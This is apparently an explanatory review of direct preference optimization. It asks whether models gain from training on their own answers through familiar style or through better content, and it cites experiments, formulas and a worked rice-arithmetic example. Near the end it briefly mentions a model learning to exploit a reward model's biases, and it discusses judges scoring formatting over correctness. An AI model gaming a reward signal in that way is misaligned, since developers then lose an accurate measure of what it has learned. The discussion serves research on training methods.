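# Separating stylistic familiarity from content quality in preference optimization

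## What is mixed together when a model learns from its own answers?

Preference optimization is a stage in training a language model, usually one of the last, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers give the model many pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, with the better answer labelled. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones and less likely to produce answers like the worse ones. The method suits goals that are easier to recognise than to spell out, such as good writing or a sensible refusal.

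The answers have to come from somewhere: people, another model, or the model in training itself. The source matters. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on outside answers and on its own, with the same scoring model labelling both sets. They measured the share of comparisons the model won on a chat benchmark, after a statistical adjustment for answer length. One round on outside answers lifted that share from 24.6% to 27.7%. One round on its own answers lifted it to 34.0%. (With another model, Zephyr, the outside answers did better.)

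Llama's answers differ from the outside ones in wording, but they also make different claims and contain different mistakes. The gain could come from the wording, the content, or both, so the Llama result doesn't establish that a model learns best from text that reads like its own. Separating the two effects requires knowing where wording and content enter the process.

### One prompt, start to finish

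The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese and English models, gives enough detail to follow a prompt all the way through, such as "A recipe for 4 people needs 300 g of rice, so how much do 10 people need?"

The model has just finished supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. It generates four answers to each prompt, which differ because sampling is random. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, is instructed to score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10 based on usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one in a preference pair, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. The developers kept a pair only if the top score was above 6, the two scores differed by at least 2 points, and the longer answer had at most 1.5 times as many tokens (word fragments) as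 the shorter. This produced 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, including some safety pairs with their own scoring rule.

The model then trains on the pairs. A third model, GPT-5.4, scores the trained model's answers to test questions. LLM-jp-4 was also evaluated on tests with known correct answers, which need no judge.

Other developers change parts of this recipe. In the original, people label the pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) instead uses a reward model for its writing data, which is a model trained to score answers as a human or AI judge would. But nearly every version involves two rounds of judging, one to label the pairs and one to grade the result, and in both rounds the judge sees wording and substance together.

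### The loss

The training step in the LLM-jp-4 pipeline is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a shortcut past an older procedure that first trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning. DPO adjusts the language model directly, by minimising this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-\beta\,h(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

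Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole answer $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities, and $\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting model. $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, so it measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point (0.5 for LLM-jp-4, 0.1 for Index SLM), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1.

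At the first step the two models are identical, so both log ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer later rises by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the inner bracket equals 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss drops to 0.31.

The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can be written as $\beta$ times the log ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the subtraction, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

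Nothing in the loss separates the tokens that spell "750 g" from the tokens that spell "Let's work this out!". Both kinds add to the log-probability of the answer. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where the loss leads if training could minimise it perfectly. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, with the two drawn independently. The best possible model is then

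$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent is 2, so an answer three times as likely among the chosen as among the rejected gets nine times its old weight, before rescaling. The formula gives the same increase whether the threefold difference comes from sound arithmetic or from bullet points.

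### Who wrote it, and how it reads

Preference data are on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever picks the next action, which here is the next token. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts only text from the current version of the model as on-policy, so text from its earlier versions is off-policy, as is text from teachers and human experts. By this standard, the LLM-jp-4 pairs are on-policy only until the first update, because the developers sampled all the answers beforehand. Looser definitions also include answers from a recent checkpoint.

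According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, built 125,000 off-policy pairs. Every chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and every rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The report *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that further imitation of Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the model worse, but pairing the same text with much poorer text still gave a useful training signal.

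"On-policy" and "off-policy" describe where an answer came from, not how it reads. On-policy-looking data are answers that resemble the model's own output, whoever produced them. An outside answer can look on-policy because it came from another model that learned from similar text, or because someone rewrote it to resemble the model's output.

A model's own answers may also differ from what it would usually write. The Index SLM team needed refusals to serve as chosen answers to unsafe requests. They first tried human-written refusals, then tried refusals the model wrote under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and adopted the model's. Because the model wrote these under special instructions, they may be unlike what it would write without them. Switching from human to model refusals also changed both the author and the wording, and possibly the stated grounds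 for refusing, so the team's choice doesn't show which of these mattered.

### Style and content in the rice problem

Style is an answer's word choice, syntax, length, layout and tone, with the claims and reasoning held fixed. Content is the answer's claims and reasoning steps, whether they are correct, and how much they cover. Here are four answers to the rice question.

| | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
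| Plain | Each person needs 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g, so ten people need 75 × 10 = 750 g. | Each person needs 300 ÷ 4 = 70 g, so ten people need 70 × 10 = 700 g. |
| Listed | Let's work this out!<br>• Per person: 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g<br>• For ten people: 75 × 10 = 750 g | Let's work this out!<br>• Per person: 300 ÷ 4 = 70 g<br>• For ten people: 70 × 10 = 700 g |

Moving down a column changes the style and leaves the arithmetic alone. Moving along a row puts an error into an otherwise identical text.

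Style and content are rarely easy to separate in real answers, and scholars have never agreed on a definition of style. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), which introduced a test of how well models capture style, describes it as "how" something is said as opposed to "what" is said, and acknowledges that the two are hard to distinguish. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a work on detecting AI-written peer reviews, divides style into three levels. The lowest is vocabulary and syntax, the second is tone, transitions and the order of arguments, and the third is statistical traces, such as stock phrases and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. By that definition, an answer could be familiar to a model in ways that no human reader would notice.

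Some changes of wording preserve meaning. *A Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Perspective for Understanding Style in Text* (2019) gives the example of switching between active and passive voice, and contrasts this with making a vague sentence specific, which alters the meaning. Any experiment that rewrites answers "in another style" assumes that its changes preserve meaning.

For language models, step-by-step layout can be both style and content. Shortening the listed answer to "750 g" makes it terser, which is a change of style, but it also removes the reasoning. That loss matters more for a model than for a person, because a model produces each token based on the tokens before it. Once "75 g" is written, the multiplication that follows is easy. A model that learns to lay out its steps may therefore get more calculations right.

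Length raises the same difficulty. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for reward models, presents each right and wrong answer in formatted, plain and concise styles. GPT-4o produced the plain version by removing the formatting and keeping the content, but it produced the concise version by writing a summary. Correct chat answers shrank from an average of 351 tokens to 40, which is too short to cover the same content.

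Content quality also includes more than a correct final answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths pairs in all four combinations: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. The model's score on maths tests rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the combination. Right over wrong produced the largest gain, but even wrong over right produced some improvement. A higher maths score is therefore weak evidence that the pairs taught correctness. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the quality of the reasoning. Familiar style may also have contributed, because a smaller model from the same family wrote all the answers.

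### Familiarity, contrast and bias

Stylistic familiarity is how close an answer's style is to the style the model being trained already uses. If that model usually writes lists, both list answers to the rice question are familiar to it, including the wrong one, and the two plain answers are not. Familiarity depends on the model, so for one that writes plain prose, the plain answers would be the familiar ones. The idea that models learn best from text that reads like their own is about familiarity.

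Within-pair style contrast is the difference in style between the chosen and the rejected answer of one pair. If the listed correct answer beats the plain wrong one, the model can lower its loss by favouring lists and learn no arithmetic at all. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on this shortcut. They take a yes-or-no feature, such as the use of bullet points, and ask how often it alone would identify the chosen answer, with ties settled by a coin toss. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, independently of each other, that accuracy is

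$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the two models show the feature. With lists in 90% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones, the lists alone give the right verdict 80% of the time, and more data from the same two models will not dilute the effect.

When one model writes both answers, the two rates start out equal. The labeller can still make them differ by picking the listed answer more often. This preference can come from judge style bias, the part of a judge's score that depends on style when content is equal. For the rice question, this bias is the score of the listed correct answer minus the score of the plain correct answer.

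In one example of such a bias from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence linking Schrödinger's cat to quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly put in. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on ordinary preference data and found the same pattern across a whole benchmark. The model picked the correct answer 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style, and 87.6% when the correct one was longer or more heavily formatted. When the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy fell to 42.4%, worse than guessing.

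A biased judge can affect both labelling and final grading. In labelling, its bias becomes a difference between the chosen and rejected answers. In grading, it can give a higher score to a model that has only learned a layout the judge favours, even if the training pairs were faultless.

The rice answers show how familiarity and contrast vary independently. All four pairs below teach the same arithmetic to the list-writing model.

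| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Familiar to the model | Style contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed, correct | Listed, wrong | Both | None |
| Plain, correct | Plain, wrong | Neither | None |
| Listed, correct | Plain, wrong | Chosen only | Favours lists |
| Plain, correct | Listed, wrong | Rejected only | Favours plain prose |

An experimenter could test familiarity by training one copy of the model on pairs in which both answers are lists and another on pairs in which both are plain, so that neither set contains a contrast in style. To remedy contrast, the experimenter could match styles within each pair or balance the dataset so that lists are as common among rejected answers as among chosen ones. This doesn't remove familiarity, because a dataset made up entirely of lists is perfectly matched but also entirely familiar. The table omits judge bias because it is a property of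 the judge. A program can replace the judge on the rice question by checking for 750 g, but for an essay or a piece of advice, someone has to measure how the judge scores equal content in different styles.

Existing pipelines apply these controls only in part. The length limit in LLM-jp-4 restricts contrast in length, but layout and tone can still vary. Sun and colleagues used one labelling model for both of their datasets, which keeps the labelling rule constant, but the same bias can produce different contrasts in different texts. Their length adjustment corrects only for the final judge's length bias. Llama's extra six points could therefore still come from familiar wording, style contrast, a judge's bias toward certain layouts, or better content.

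## Do a model's own answers make better preference data, and by how much?

In 2024, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argued for using a model's own answers (on-policy data) in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, and Tang, Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. It is unclear how well these results apply to ordinary chat models. Li and Khashabi (2025) note in *SIMPLEMIX* that Tajwar and colleagues worked in a controlled setting unlike normal chat training, and that the advantage Tang and colleagues found was smallest on general chat questions. Other comparisons changed the training algorithm along with the data, typically by comparing DPO on a fixed dataset with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples from the model as it trains. More recent experiments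 keep the algorithm fixed and change only where the answers come from.

### Two rounds on UltraFeedback

The Llama scores of 27.7% and 34.0% come from a larger experiment, in which Sun and colleagues trained three models for two rounds each. They took about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt from a range of language models, all scored by GPT-4. An outside pair consisted of the top-scoring answer and one of the other three, picked at random. An own pair consisted of two samples from the model in training. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, then labeled one answer in each pair as chosen. The second round started from the newly trained model, which generated a new set of own answers.

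The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers. These are the length-controlled win rates, in percent:

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Outside | None | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own | None | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Outside | Outside | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
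| Outside | Own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own | Outside | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own | Own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama did better after training on its own answers than on outside answers every time. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from outside answers in the first round, but after that round, its own answers added 12.5 points and more outside answers added only 3.0. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got worse when it trained on its own answers first. Before these experiments, Meta had already put Llama through preference training, whereas Zephyr and Phi-2 had only learned to imitate example chats.

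The size of the effect also depends on the loss. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another preference-training method, the first-round advantage Llama gained from training on its own answers shrank from 6.3 points to 2.2.

Answer length also changed. Zephyr's average answer grew from 824 characters to 1,903 after the outside round, but only to 1,278 after the round on its own answers. Llama's shrank from 1,924 to 1,605 after the outside round and grew to 2,014 after the round on its own answers. For both models, the data that did better in the first round also produced longer answers. Before the length adjustment, the outside round lowered Llama's win rate from 24.5% to 22.9%.

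### Two stages, or just better answers?

Sun and colleagues explain the reversal by dividing training into two stages. A weak model rarely produces a good answer, so comparing two of its samples reveals little about the judge's preferences. In this "preference injection" stage, the model needs varied answers from other sources. Once it can write good answers, it enters a "preference fine-tuning" stage, where the quality of the answers matters more than their variety.

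To separate these properties from authorship, they trained Zephyr on pairs written entirely by Llama. Llama's answers were good. In length-controlled comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random one to UltraFeedback's chosen answer 58.8% of the time. In the first round, training on Llama's answers raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own answers and 12.7 for the UltraFeedback mixture. So for an untrained Zephyr, authorship made no visible difference, although the higher quality of Llama's answers may have offset a penalty for unfamiliar wording.

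The second round seems to favour a model's own answers more. It started from the Zephyr already trained on UltraFeedback. Training on Llama's pairs added 8.6 points, and training on Zephyr's own pairs added 12.5. Llama's answers were probably no worse than Zephyr's, since untrained Llama scored 24.6% on the benchmark and this Zephyr scored 20.8%. But the four-point advantage appears only after adjusting for length. Without that adjustment, Llama's pairs led to a score of 37.0% and Zephyr's own pairs to 36.9%.

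There is also a problem with what "diversity" means here. Sun and colleagues measure it as the average difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers,

$$\text{Div} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w^i\mid x^i)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l^i\mid x^i)\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. They follow it during training and find that it swings widely for UltraFeedback pairs and stays near zero for Llama's. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so length alone can produce a large difference. If each token contributes about −0.5, a 300-token answer has a log-probability of −150 and a 200-token answer has −100, even if they read alike. Unfamiliar vocabulary has a similar effect. What Zephyr gained from "diverse" pairs may therefore have come partly from within-pair style contrast.

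Their practical rule for choosing data is easier to interpret. PairRM compares the model's answers with the outside ones on 2,000 prompts, and the developer trains on whichever kind wins more often. At the start, Llama's answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After Zephyr was trained on outside pairs, its share rose to 66%, and its own answers became the better training data at the same point. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B stayed below half throughout, and outside pairs were the better training data for both in every comparison. The formula in the paper swaps the two win counts, but the algorithm and the results fit only the rule as described here.

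The rule failed once, when Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons after a first round of training on its own answers but still improved more with outside pairs. Otherwise the rule worked well, and it ignores who wrote an answer and whether the wording is familiar. Most of the reversals in the table follow from which answers PairRM scores higher. This is evidence that quality as scored by a judge matters, but it doesn't yet show that content does.

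### A near-tie that hides a split by task

Li and Khashabi found a much smaller difference between the two sources. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a stronger reward model to choose the best and worst answers. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 24.4% to 27.3% with its own answers and to 27.9% with outside answers. For Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training, the win rate rose from 8.5% to 15.2% with its own answers and to 14.2% with outside answers.

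The effect of using a model's own answers varies by type of question, which the averages don't show. With its own answers, Llama-3.1's win rate on AlpacaEval was 5.7 points higher than with outside answers on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding prompts, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts in all, so each category is small. Li and Khashabi found no sign that answer length explains the split, because the advantage of own answers did not grow with response length.

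If familiar wording helped learning in general, it should help with stories and recommendations too. Familiarity might matter mainly for reasoning, where a model has to continue its own steps, but content explains the split at least as well. In mathematics, comparing two of the model's own attempts can expose an error it actually makes, while in creative writing, responses from several other models provide ideas that its own would lack.

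Li and Khashabi also compared quality with familiarity directly, using only outside pairs. They ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by total reward score, by log-probability under the starting model, and by two other criteria, then trained on the top 10% to 50%. Selecting by reward worked best at every cut except 50%. This suggests that quality matters more than familiarity, but the test puts familiarity at a disadvantage. Summed log-probability falls with every extra token, so ranking by it favours short answers as well as familiar ones.

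Mixing equal parts of the model's own data and outside data, while keeping the total number of pairs the same, worked better than using either source alone. The win rates were 29.4% for Llama-3.1 and 20.6% for Tulu. Getting more varied answers from Llama itself did not replace the outside data. Both sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choices more random, and prompting for different answers lowered the answers' reward scores and the final win rate.

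### Own answers against a much stronger model's

UltraFeedback contains answers from models of very uneven ability, so comparing a model's own answers with "outside" answers in these experiments partly means comparing one model with a mix of models. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison before introducing its own method, in which the model being trained continues an opening written by a stronger one. The comparison used five answers per prompt from the model in training and five from a much larger model. A reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst of each five to form a pair, so each dataset came from a single model and both used the same selection rule. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were as follows.

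| Model trained | Source of prompts | Outside author | Own pairs | Outside pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B | 68.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | UltraFeedback | Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 | 65.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | UltraFeedback | Athene-70B | 68.4 | 57.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Infinity-Preference | Qwen2.5-72B | 67.7 | 67.4 |
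| Gemma-2-9B | HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 56.7 | 53.0 |

Training on pairs of a model's own answers beat training on pairs from the larger Qwen model every time, usually by one to four points, even though ArmoRM rated Qwen's answers higher. On UltraFeedback, Qwen's answers had an average reward of 0.151, compared with 0.144 for Llama's and 0.147 for Gemma's. Average reward alone would have predicted the opposite result, so this is some of the best evidence that a model's own answers have an advantage beyond the quality a reward model measures.

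A model's own answers may have that advantage because their style is familiar, because their content is within the model's reach, or both. Qwen's answers were unfamiliar in wording, scoring about 0.6 for Llama and 0.54 for Gemma on a scale where text typical of the trained model scores close to 1. But they also contained facts the smaller model may not have known and arguments it may not have been able to follow.

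In the Athene row, the choice of outside model mattered more than whether the answers came from one. Gemma did 8.6 points worse with Athene's pairs than with Qwen's, a bigger difference than the one between Qwen's pairs and Gemma's own.

The Llama row can also be compared with Sun and colleagues' result, because both teams trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and used the same benchmark. In one experiment, training on the model's own answers raised the score by 9 points, 6.3 more than training on outside answers. In the other, it raised the score by 25 points, 1.2 more than outside answers did. The experiments used different reward models, numbers of candidates and sources of outside answers, and those choices affected the final score more than whether the answers were the model's own. There is therefore no single figure for how much a model's own answers help.

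The advantage also disappeared here with a less developed model. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B that had been through little more than supervised fine-tuning, and it did much better with Qwen's pairs than with its own. They suggest that unfamiliar text harms such a model less, so the higher reward of the outside answers decides the outcome. Sun and colleagues' Zephyr is also Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning, so the two reversals are less independent than they look. Size alone doesn't explain them, since Gemma-2-2B, a small but fully trained chat model, scored 50.4% with its own pairs and 50.7% with Qwen's.

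### The chosen answer does most of the work

So far "quality" has referred to a whole dataset, but Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. For each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five answers and ranked them from best to worst with a reward model. They then trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had a win rate of 12.7% before this training, on different pairings of these answers.

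When the worst answer was always the rejected one, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 26.7%, 30.9% and 36.5% as the chosen answer moved up through the four higher ranks. When the best answer was always the chosen one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer was rejected. The size of the reward gap mattered little by itself. When Pan and colleagues widened it by changing only the rejected answers, results improved by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Better chosen answers with roughly the same gap improved results by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

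They also considered a setup in which the chosen answers are fixed and the model writes a new rejected answer at every step. They show that DPO then comes close to plain imitation of the chosen answers. Early in training, each pair pushes the weights towards $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and away from $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ with about equal force. ($\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest.) If the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the model itself, its contribution averages out to nothing:

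$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so pushing down on answers in proportion to how often the model produces them causes no net change. This leaves the push towards the chosen answer and a small penalty for drifting from the reference model. In practice, the two methods finished close together, at 37.6% for DPO with fresh rejected answers and 35.8% for imitation.

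A smaller experiment makes it harder to attribute the benefit of a model's own answers to how easy they are to imitate. Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers as good as before and mixed in rejected answers from the model itself. With 10% of these, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen answers were poor, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The model's own text was the rejected answer in those pairs, so training was making familiar wording less likely. The gain may have come from training on mistakes the model really makes. It may also have come because the pairs now differed in authorship, which gives the model a stylistic cue to follow.

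Pan and colleagues define quality as a reward-model score, so their results don't show which property of the better answers the model learned. Choosing better answers is still sound advice for someone building a dataset.

### When one study credits provenance

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) draw a much firmer conclusion in *CROCO*. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, on its own answers in seven languages. The model answered each prompt 64 times, and a reward model scored the results. They used the top-scoring answer as the chosen one and the answer scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. An answer with that score is poor but usually still an attempt at the task. They then repeated the procedure with answers from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model, and tested both versions on EuroEval, a collection of reading, knowledge and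 language tests.

EuroLLM's own answers did better than aya's, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that "on-policy provenance, not data quality, drives the gap". The evidence is weaker than that sentence suggests. The researchers trained EuroLLM on seven languages, separately and together, which gives 14 comparisons with the untrained model for each set of answers. Training on its own answers improved the score in 10 of them, and training on aya's answers did so in 8. Averaged over the languages, its own answers raised the score by about 0.7 points in single-language training and 0.4 in joint training, while aya's raised it by 0.1 and 0.2. In Danish, aya's answers were the better training data in both settings.

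The advantage of the model's own answers in single-language training comes entirely from Italian, where they gained 3.6 points on just three test sets. Over the other six languages, the two sources have the same average gain, just under 0.2 points. Joint training shows a steadier advantage for own answers, about half a point without Italian.

Even if the difference is real, swapping EuroLLM for aya changed more than the source of the answers. Aya has a third as many parameters, and the reward model used to build the pairs gave its answers lower average rewards in every language, so lower quality could explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues also sampled EuroLLM at a temperature of 0.7 and aya at 0.1, where 64 answers to one prompt tend to be nearly identical. If the aya pairs in this comparison came from those samples, the answers in each pair differed less. The swap also changed the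 wording of the answers, as any change of model would.

Zhang and colleagues write that the effect appears whichever model supplies the outside data, but they tried only one outside supplier and one trained model. They could also have trained aya on EuroLLM's answers. Aya's own answers would then have been the weaker ones, so if aya still learned more from them, quality could not be the explanation. The *InCo-DPO* comparison has that form, and its small models learned more from their own answers than from those of a much larger model. It is therefore better evidence for using a model's own answers than Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

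### Whose answers, and how old?

Whether answers are "on-policy" depends on which model wrote them (authorship) and how much that model has changed since (freshness). These experiments mostly vary the two together. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps authorship the same and varies only freshness.

The researchers wanted to shorten the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without losing accuracy. The model answers each question several times, and is then trained to imitate the answers that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens. In the fresh version, the model writes new answers at every training step. In the stale version, it writes enough answers for 50 steps at once and trains on that fixed set before writing the next. It does this seven times. Both versions use the same filter and the same number of questions.

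On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the fresh version quickly shortened its answers and kept its accuracy. The stale version shortened them only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy. The model had written all the training text itself, at most 50 steps earlier, so using its own text was not enough to get the better result. Unfamiliar style, in the ordinary sense, probably doesn't explain the difference, because a model's prose would not change that much in a few dozen steps. Small statistical differences between successive versions of the model may still matter.

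It is unclear how far the finding applies to preference pairs. Zhao and colleagues trained only by imitation, without rejected answers or a frozen reference model. Their goal was brevity, and what counts as short changes during training, so an answer that was short for the model 50 steps ago may be long for it now.

The only direct test with preference pairs suggests the opposite. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO on EuroLLM's stored answers with a version that sampled new answers during training. Scores on the Danish tests rose by about 0.6 points with the stored answers and changed by at most 0.2 points with the new ones. The version with new answers had only 16 candidates per prompt instead of 64, and Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive. They suspect that a model that keeps optimising against the same reward model learns to exploit that reward model's biases.

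In Sun and colleagues' second round, training on new answers that Llama had generated itself raised its score from 34.0% to 44.5%. Some of that gain may come from longer training rather than from fresh answers, because Sun and colleagues didn't test a version that reused the first round's answers in the second.

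## Why would familiar wording change what the loss teaches?

DPO's loss has no term for who wrote an answer or the style it is written in. If familiar wording affects what the model learns, it has to do so through the gradient, which sets how each training step changes the model's weights.

### The gradient, term by term

For a single pair, let $m=\beta h(y_w)-\beta h(y_l)$ be the margin, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model never changes, so the weights affect $h(y)$ only through $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The chain rule then gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

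$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sigma(-m)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The loss pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one with the same weight, $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The weight is largest for pairs where the model has moved towards the rejected answer since training began, and it shrinks as the model separates the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without the $\sigma(-m)$ factor.

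The reference model appears only inside that weight. At the first step the margin is zero for every pair, so $\sigma(-m)$ is one half, and familiar and unfamiliar pairs get the same weight, $\beta/2$. For example, a pair with log-probabilities of −50 and −60 is weighted the same as a pair with −400 and −450.

### Do unlikely answers get a vanishing gradient?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come to the opposite conclusion in *P²-DPO*. They train models that answer questions about images, and prefer the model's own answers partly because they think unlikely answers from outside the model produce almost no gradient. They argue that as the reference probability of a chosen answer goes to zero, the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the margin $m$ go to infinity, so $\sigma(-m)$ goes to zero.

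$\pi_\theta$ starts as a copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is smaller, $\pi_\theta$ starts equally small and their ratio is still one. This differs from the argument, in which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ shrinks while $\pi_\theta$ stays fixed. With $\beta=0.1$, $\sigma(-m)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01 only once the chosen answer has gained 46 more units of log-probability than the rejected one, and by then the model has learned to tell the pair apart.

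Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, point out that DPO's implied reward is undefined for an answer with a reference probability of exactly zero. This never happens with a language model, because the softmax function that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues also define an answer as on-policy if its reference probability exceeds a small constant. This definition is hard to apply because the probability of a whole answer falls so fast with length. An average log-probability of −0.36 per token is ordinary for text a model wrote itself, but it gives a 200-token answer a probability of about $5\times10^{-32}$.

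The weight does vanish later in training, but because the gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities grows. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) follows GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, through 1,000 passes over 100 pairs. The average gap grew from 11.7 after the first pass to 54.0 after 100 passes and 128.6 at the end. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose gap had grown by 42 would have a $\sigma(-m)$ of about 0.014. Pairs that are easy to separate lose their weight first, and a consistent difference in wording makes a pair easy to separate. This would fit the fast loss collapse seen with mixed-source pairs.

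### Improbable tokens get larger pushes

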